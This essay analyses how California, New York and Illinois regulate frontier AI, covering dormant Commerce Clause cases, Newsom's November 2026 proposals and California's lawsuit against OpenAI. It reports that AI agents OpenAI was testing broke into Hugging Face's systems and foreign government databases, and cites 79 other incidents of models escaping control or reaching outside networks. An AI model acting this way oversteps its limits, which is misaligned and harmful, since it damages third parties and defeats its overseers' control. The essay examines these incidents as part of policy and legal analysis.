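The state laws themselves leave some room for Congress to set the rules. According to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), all three let a state agency identify a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer can then file a declaration that it will follow the federal standard instead. Following that standard counts as complying with the corresponding state duty, and breaking the federal standard violates state law.

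New York, like California, limits the option to incident reports, whereas Illinois extends it to safety frameworks and outside audits.

These clauses reduce duplication but give people outside California little control. State officials decide which federal standards qualify, and they cannot accept a more lenient one. If Congress set a national deadline of 30 days for incident reports, a developer would still have to report to California within 15, unless Congress also pre-empted the state's deadline. California's expert advisers had recommended something similar in June 2025. Their report, quoted by GovTech, supported "critical pathways for federal action" provided that the federal action protected consumers to a comparable degree.

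The clauses may also help the state laws survive. Courts sometimes find that a federal law displaces state law even though Congress did not say so. Morrison Foerster's lawyers think this is less likely when a state has provided a way for the two sets of rules to work together.

### What developers impose on outsiders without state rules

If California repealed SB 53, people in Ohio and Kenya would still have no vote on frontier AI. The developers would decide how to test and secure their models, and those decisions would still affect people in both places.

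In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share models. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public. OpenAI has since acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or models gained access to outside networks, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

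A critic can answer that the democratic principle applies to governments, which can compel people, and not to companies, whose customers can leave. That answer works for someone who dislikes a chatbot's new version, but leaving would not have protected Hugging Face, because the agents broke in from outside. A critic could better argue that the incident is a reason to have a regulator somewhere, not necessarily in Sacramento. That argument is weaker for now because the federal alternative is largely voluntary. The White House has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, under commitments the companies chose to make.

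### Newsom's November 2026 proposals

SB 53 is an easy case for its defenders because it is mostly about disclosure. Governor Newsom has since proposed much more. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes recommendations that his administration released on November 18:

- The state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies.
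- Independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment.
- Companies would need verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

The plan would also cut the deadline for reporting most incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Newsweek.

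A disclosure rule puts little of its burden on people outside California and gives them some of its benefit. In SB 53's findings, as AGORA reproduces them, the legislature gives informing "the government and the public" as a reason for mandatory reporting. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation agrees in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law lets the public and independent experts criticize what companies do, but points out that nobody has to verify what the companies publish. Independent testing would make the public documents more trustworthy for readers everywhere, but it could also delay releases everywhere, which would put more of the burden on outsiders than SB 53 does.

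A shutdown order takes a service away from people outside California. Newsweek reports that the plan describes several layers of intervention rather than a single off switch, so some measures might be narrow. But if a model has escaped its developer's control, stopping it only in California would achieve very little, and an effective order would have to cover servers in other states and countries. A clinic in Kenya that relies on the model to translate for patients would then lose the service because of a decision by officials whom no Kenyan elected. Other countries can add their own rules to California's, but they can't make a developer offer a model that California has ordered it to switch off.

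The order might still be in the clinic's interest, because a model that attacks computer networks can do damage in Kenya too. Californians use the same models, so state officials would have some reason not to act rashly, but much less reason to notice a use that matters mainly abroad. Thierer's complaint that state officials lack classified intelligence has more force here than against SB 53. A company can publish a framework without secret information, but officials may need such information to judge whether a model poses an emergency. If influence should match what people have at stake, a shutdown needs much broader consent than a disclosure rule does. An order that lapsed after a few days unless a federal agency renewed it would need less broad consent than an open-ended one.

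The cap on self-improvement raises the same objection, though less visibly, because nobody would lose a service they already have. State senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill that would limit the share of computing power that the largest developers devote to this work and make them wait before using a new model to train others. Focal News reports that the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving companies, and that California's Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter. A state agency would therefore decide how soon people everywhere get more capable models, along with any cures or dangers those models bring. The cap could also last indefinitely, unlike an emergency order, which ends with the emergency. Its supporters can reply that five companies already make this decision for the same people, with no obligation to consult them.

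Newsom has asked Congress and President Trump to adopt the plan or to treat it as a floor, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). If Congress took up the plan, Ohio's representatives would have a vote on it. A federal floor would let other states be stricter than California's plan but not more lenient.

Whether the proposals become law depends largely on Xavier Becerra, who succeeds Newsom in January 2027. In September, while still a candidate, Becerra had not committed to two AI safety requirements that Newsom wanted, according to CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026). By November he was calling Newsom's report "a starting point that I will build on". *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026) quotes his promise to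 put standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority" into law. He did not mention a cap on self-improvement. Newsom would like a special session of the legislature so that new laws could take effect immediately, but the decision to call one is more likely to fall to Becerra.

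## The reply that the laboratories are in California, and its legal limits

Supporters of SB 53 have an answer to the complaint about votes that does not depend on anything Congress does. They can say that California is regulating its own companies:

1. SB 53 regulates training decisions, testing, security and reporting, and most of that work happens in California.
2. A state may regulate companies in its territory and what they do there.
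3. A state keeps that authority even when the work has effects elsewhere.

California may therefore regulate the laboratories, whoever uses their models, just as Michigan sets workplace rules for factories that sell cars in Ohio.

Officials rely on all three steps but seldom set them all out. In 2024, when Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53, he cited the number of leading AI companies in the state and accepted a responsibility to regulate the industry. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in 2026, calls California "home to many of the companies at the forefront of AI research".

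Opponents of the state laws also accept that a state may regulate what happens inside its borders. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) quote the Supreme Court to that effect in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*. Both work for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups and so has a financial interest in lighter regulation. They dispute how far a state law may change what companies do elsewhere.

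### Where the regulated work happens

Anthropic and OpenAI do most of the regulated work in California. Managers and researchers in San Francisco decide how to train a model, which tests to run and when to release it. The computation often runs in data centers in other states. Texas has authority over what happens at a data center in Texas, but California keeps its authority over the staff who direct the training.

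The claim that the laboratories are in California is weaker for Google DeepMind, which does much of its research in London, and for xAI, which has trained its models in Memphis. It fails for Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and the Chinese developers, at least for the work they do at their own headquarters. California's authority over them comes mainly from their sales to Californians.

New York has a much weaker claim as a home state. Several large developers have offices there, but none of the best-known ones is headquartered there, so the RAISE Act depends mainly on New Yorkers using the models. Illinois is in the same position.

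OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, although they do almost none of their work there. Under a long-standing rule, the state of incorporation governs a company's internal affairs, such as its directors' duties. This gives Delaware some say over who controls the company, but no special power over how the company tests a model. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it negotiated with the attorneys general of both Delaware and California.

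### Three Supreme Court cases

The dormant Commerce Clause limits what a state may do to commerce elsewhere, partly because people elsewhere can't vote in that state. Legislators have reason to favor voters over outsiders, so judges are suspicious of laws that place the burden on outsiders. In *Minnesota v. Clover Leaf Creamery* (1981), the Supreme Court thought abuse less likely when a law also burdens major businesses inside the state. SB 53 does well by that standard, because OpenAI, Google and Meta can lobby in Sacramento and a badly designed rule would hurt them at least as much as a developer in Seattle. But these companies are poor representatives of users in Ohio, whose interests may differ from theirs.

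*Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989) is the main case most helpful to critics of the state laws. Connecticut required brewers to affirm that their prices to wholesalers there were no higher than in the neighboring states. A brewer therefore had to consider Connecticut's rule when it set a price in Massachusetts. The Supreme Court struck the law down, holding that a state may not regulate commerce wholly outside its borders, even if that commerce has effects inside them. The critical question, it said, was whether a law's practical effect was to control conduct in other states. Read broadly, that test would threaten any state law that companies find easiest to follow everywhere.

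In *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), Arizona had ordered a cantaloupe grower to pack its melons in Arizona instead of at its plant 31 miles away in California, so that the boxes would carry Arizona's name. To comply, the grower would have had to build a packing plant costing about $200,000. The Court held that an even-handed law stands unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". It concluded that improving the reputation of Arizona's melons did not justify the cost of a second plant.

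The Court narrowed both lines of attack in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California's voters had banned the sale of pork from breeding pigs kept in spaces too small to turn around in, or from the offspring of those pigs. Almost all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so nearly all the farmers who had to rebuild their barns were outside California. The producers argued that California was in effect dictating how farmers in Iowa and North Carolina kept their animals.

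All nine justices agreed that a law is not automatically invalid just because it in practice controls commerce elsewhere. Justice Gorsuch wrote that *Healy* was a case about protectionism, in which Connecticut had sought to benefit its own consumers at the expense of other states.

The justices split over whether the burden was excessive, and the producers lost by five votes to four. Gorsuch, Thomas and Barrett thought that judges have no way to weigh farmers' costs against voters' moral objection to cruelty. Sotomayor and Kagan accepted the *Pike* test but thought the producers had not alleged a substantial burden. Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh and Jackson thought the producers had alleged one, and would have sent the case back to the lower court. Perault and Ramaswamy point out that Roberts took seriously both the total cost, put at $290 million to $348 million, and the law's effects on producers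 who might never sell in California. Six justices kept the *Pike* test, so a state law with high enough costs could still fail it.

### How the cases apply to SB 53 and the RAISE Act

SB 53 is easiest to defend legally when it applies to a company such as Anthropic, whose staff do the regulated work in San Francisco. In that case, California is regulating activity within its own borders.

A developer in Washington State that sells its model to Californians is more like the pork producers, and *Ross* suggests California may set conditions on those sales. But the pork law left an Iowa farmer free to raise pigs for other states in any way those states allowed. The framework SB 53 requires has to cover even models the developer never offers in California. *Ross* did not decide whether a state can impose that kind of condition on companies that want to sell there.

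SB 53 is most vulnerable to legal challenge when applied to a Texas company whose model is used only by its own staff in Texas. In 1982, four justices condemned an Illinois law on corporate takeovers, which could apply to transactions with no connection to Illinois, as direct regulation of other states' commerce. The Supreme Court distinguished the pork law from that law in *Ross*, but lower courts still apply the rule against such regulation. Perault and Ramaswamy cite a 2025 decision in which a federal appeals court struck down a Minnesota law because it controlled the prices that drug manufacturers charged wholesalers in other states.

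A ruling for the Texas company would probably not invalidate the rest of SB 53. California courts presume that a statute does not govern conduct outside the state unless the legislature clearly intended it to. A judge could read that limit into SB 53 and leave its duties in place for everyone with a real connection to California.

The RAISE Act already has a territorial clause of this kind, but Perault and Ramaswamy describe a case that it doesn't resolve. A developer with no contracts in New York trains a model elsewhere, and another company builds a service on that model and sells it to New Yorkers. The model is now deployed in New York, so the act may apply to the original developer. A developer of open-weight models can't easily stop other companies from doing this. Perault and Ramaswamy wrote about the bill before it was amended, but the territorial clause remains.

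Under *Pike*, a court would weigh the laws' burdens on interstate commerce against their local benefits. Besides financial costs, Perault and Ramaswamy mention that paperwork on catastrophic risks may take staff away from more routine safety problems and that mandatory disclosures may burden speech. They worry most about startups, many of which have no lawyers on staff. This concern has little force against SB 53 or the amended RAISE Act, since most duties in both apply only to large developers. Their examples were the earlier RAISE bill, Colorado's AI law, and a separate California proposal on automated decisions.

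The sponsor of the RAISE Act said it would "keep everyone in the city, state, country, and world safe". In The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy*, Kevin Frazier treats such statements as an admission that legislators are trying to regulate beyond their borders. The statements don't prove this, since a state that makes a factory clean its smoke also protects people downwind in the next state. The remark could still weaken New York's case under *Pike*, which counts local benefits, because a court might credit the state only with protecting its own residents. That benefit would be substantial, since a pathogen or a cyberattack could harm millions of New Yorkers, but nobody can measure it well.

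Publishing a framework also costs a company the size of OpenAI very little, so SB 53 would probably survive the *Pike* test, but stronger measures might not. The tests and shutdown orders that Newsom proposed in November could delay a model or force its withdrawal across the country, and a court would weigh that much larger burden against the local benefits.

### Whether companies can comply one state at a time

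Frazier's best argument in The Regulatory Review essay is that laboratories can't train a separate model for each state, so a state law that changes how models are trained also regulates people who had no part in choosing that state's legislators. Frazier derives the ban on such laws from several parts of the Constitution besides the Commerce Clause, and concedes that its foundations are unsettled. *Ross* didn't rule out limits on a state's reach that come from the Constitution's structure, so the decision doesn't defeat the argument.

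The Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* uses the history of internet law to reach the opposite conclusion. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), a federal judge struck down a New York law on sending sexual material to minors online. Publishers then had no reliable way to tell who was in New York, so they would have had to follow its rule everywhere. Websites can now locate users, check their age and turn features off in particular places. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites and noted how much the internet had changed. The essay concludes that a challenger will now need concrete evidence that complying in only one state is infeasible or excessively costly.

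That answer works well for rules about how a company delivers a service, but less well for rules about training and the security of the weights, which a company can't vary by state. *Paxton* was also a free speech case and decided nothing about interstate commerce. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that existing state AI laws "do not purport to regulate conduct occurring wholly outside the state", but SB 53, read literally, does purport to regulate such conduct.

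Frazier is right that training is hard to divide by state, but this alone doesn't make a law unconstitutional. The pork producers also argued that they could not practically separate meat for California from the rest, and they lost. The difficulty hardly matters for companies in California, because the state can regulate work done in San Francisco without having to show that the company could have done it differently for Ohio.

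SB 53 is harder to defend as applied to companies outside California. Its defenders would like to say that it influences developers everywhere because it is hard to make a separate version of a model for each jurisdiction, but in court they would need to say that it places only a small burden on other states. Both claims can be true of a disclosure rule that is cheap to comply with, but they are harder to reconcile when compliance is expensive.

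### The federal task force and xAI's lawsuits

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It directed the Justice Department to challenge them and encouraged agencies to explore withholding federal money from states with "onerous" rules, as the Harvard Law Review essay recounts. The department announced an AI Litigation Task Force in January 2026. The order does not itself displace any state law, so the task force has to persuade a court that a state has violated the Constitution or that a federal statute overrides its law. The essay argues that a patchwork of state rules does not by itself violate the Constitution.

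xAI had its own complaint against California. On December 29, 2025 it sued to block AB 2013, a separate law that requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data. The law firm Goodwin (2026) counts 12 categories of information that these summaries must include. According to the trade news site PPC Land, xAI argues that the law destroys trade secrets and compels speech in violation of the First Amendment.

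Neither the free speech objection to SB 53 nor the objection about secrets depends on where a company is based. The First Amendment protects a company in San Francisco against California just as it protects one in Austin, so the laboratories' location is no defense for the law. SB 53 requires companies to publish information, and Perault and Ramaswamy note that a federal appeals court has found that comparable disclosure laws for social media violate the First Amendment. The law is somewhat better protected against the objection about secrets, because it lets developers redact them. For companies based in California, free speech is probably a more promising ground for a challenge than the Commerce Clause.

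By the summer of 2026, the dispute over AB 2013 had reached an appeals court. CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, said on its page *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that outside groups' briefs were due on July 22 and that it expected a decision later in the year.

xAI also sued Colorado on April 9, 2026, asking a court to block the state's AI Act on constitutional grounds, according to Simpson, in *xAI v. Bonta*. That act is mainly about discrimination by automated systems. Perault and Ramaswamy single it out because it has no clause limiting it to conduct or sales in Colorado. A ruling on that feature would matter for SB 53, which lacks such a clause too.

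It is unclear whether anyone has challenged SB 53 itself. Around the time it sued over AB 2013, xAI said it was complying with SB 53.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Attorney General Bonta's lawsuit of November 16, 2026 shows how much California can attempt without SB 53. After agents running on OpenAI's experimental models broke into Hugging Face in July, the state said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Most of the law's categories of reportable incident require a death, an injury or a catastrophic risk. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it in August, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

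California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI under two older laws that apply to all businesses. The complaint's caption cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, misled the public about its safeguards, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The state wants civil penalties and a court order to change how the company works. It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices in question (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and that it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the attack.

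The case fits the home-state argument closely because California is using its own law against a San Francisco company over how it ran its tests, and the victim, Hugging Face, is based in New York. The complaint also describes intrusions into foreign government databases holding health information. People in those countries can't vote in California, but they would benefit if the suit made OpenAI more careful. New York could also claim authority, because the damage reached a company there.

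California has a separate agreement with OpenAI. The company began as a nonprofit, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets in California, so its 2025 restructuring needed his cooperation. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) describes a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee that reviews the safety and security of each model. Bonta also announced that OpenAI had committed to remain in California. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said at the time that the company would not threaten to leave if the state sued it.

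*Pike* suggests why OpenAI's commitment to stay in California is useful to the state. The Court was especially suspicious of a law that forced a company to do work within a state that it could do more cheaply elsewhere. A statute ordering AI laboratories to stay would invite the same objection. By contrast, OpenAI agreed to stay as part of a settlement it wanted, although the agreement binds no other laboratory.

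### What California could still regulate after a move

A company that leaves California keeps some ties to the state. Tesla moved its headquarters from Palo Alto to Texas in 2021, then announced in 2023 that Palo Alto would be its engineering headquarters. If a laboratory registered a new head office in Nevada but left its researchers in San Francisco, California's authority over their work would change very little.

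| What connects the company to California | What the state could still regulate or sue over |
|---|---|
| Staff who work there | Their work, including testing and security |
| Customers there | The terms on which it offers them a model |
| Harm to people there | The company's responsibility for that harm |
| An agreement with the attorney general | The commitments in the agreement |
| Work it did there before leaving | Violations from that period |

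If the researchers left as well, California's strongest remaining authority would be over the models the company sold to Californians. Like the pork producers, the company could then argue that California's rules burden interstate commerce, which it can't plausibly do while the work happens in San Francisco. The state would also find it harder to question staff and obtain documents.

If a company moved its laboratory out of California, the state would lose most of its authority over models the company had not yet released. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on unreleased models. If a laboratory in Nevada tested a similar model on its own servers and the model attacked a hospital in Fresno, California could sue, but it would struggle to justify a rule about how the laboratory ran the test.
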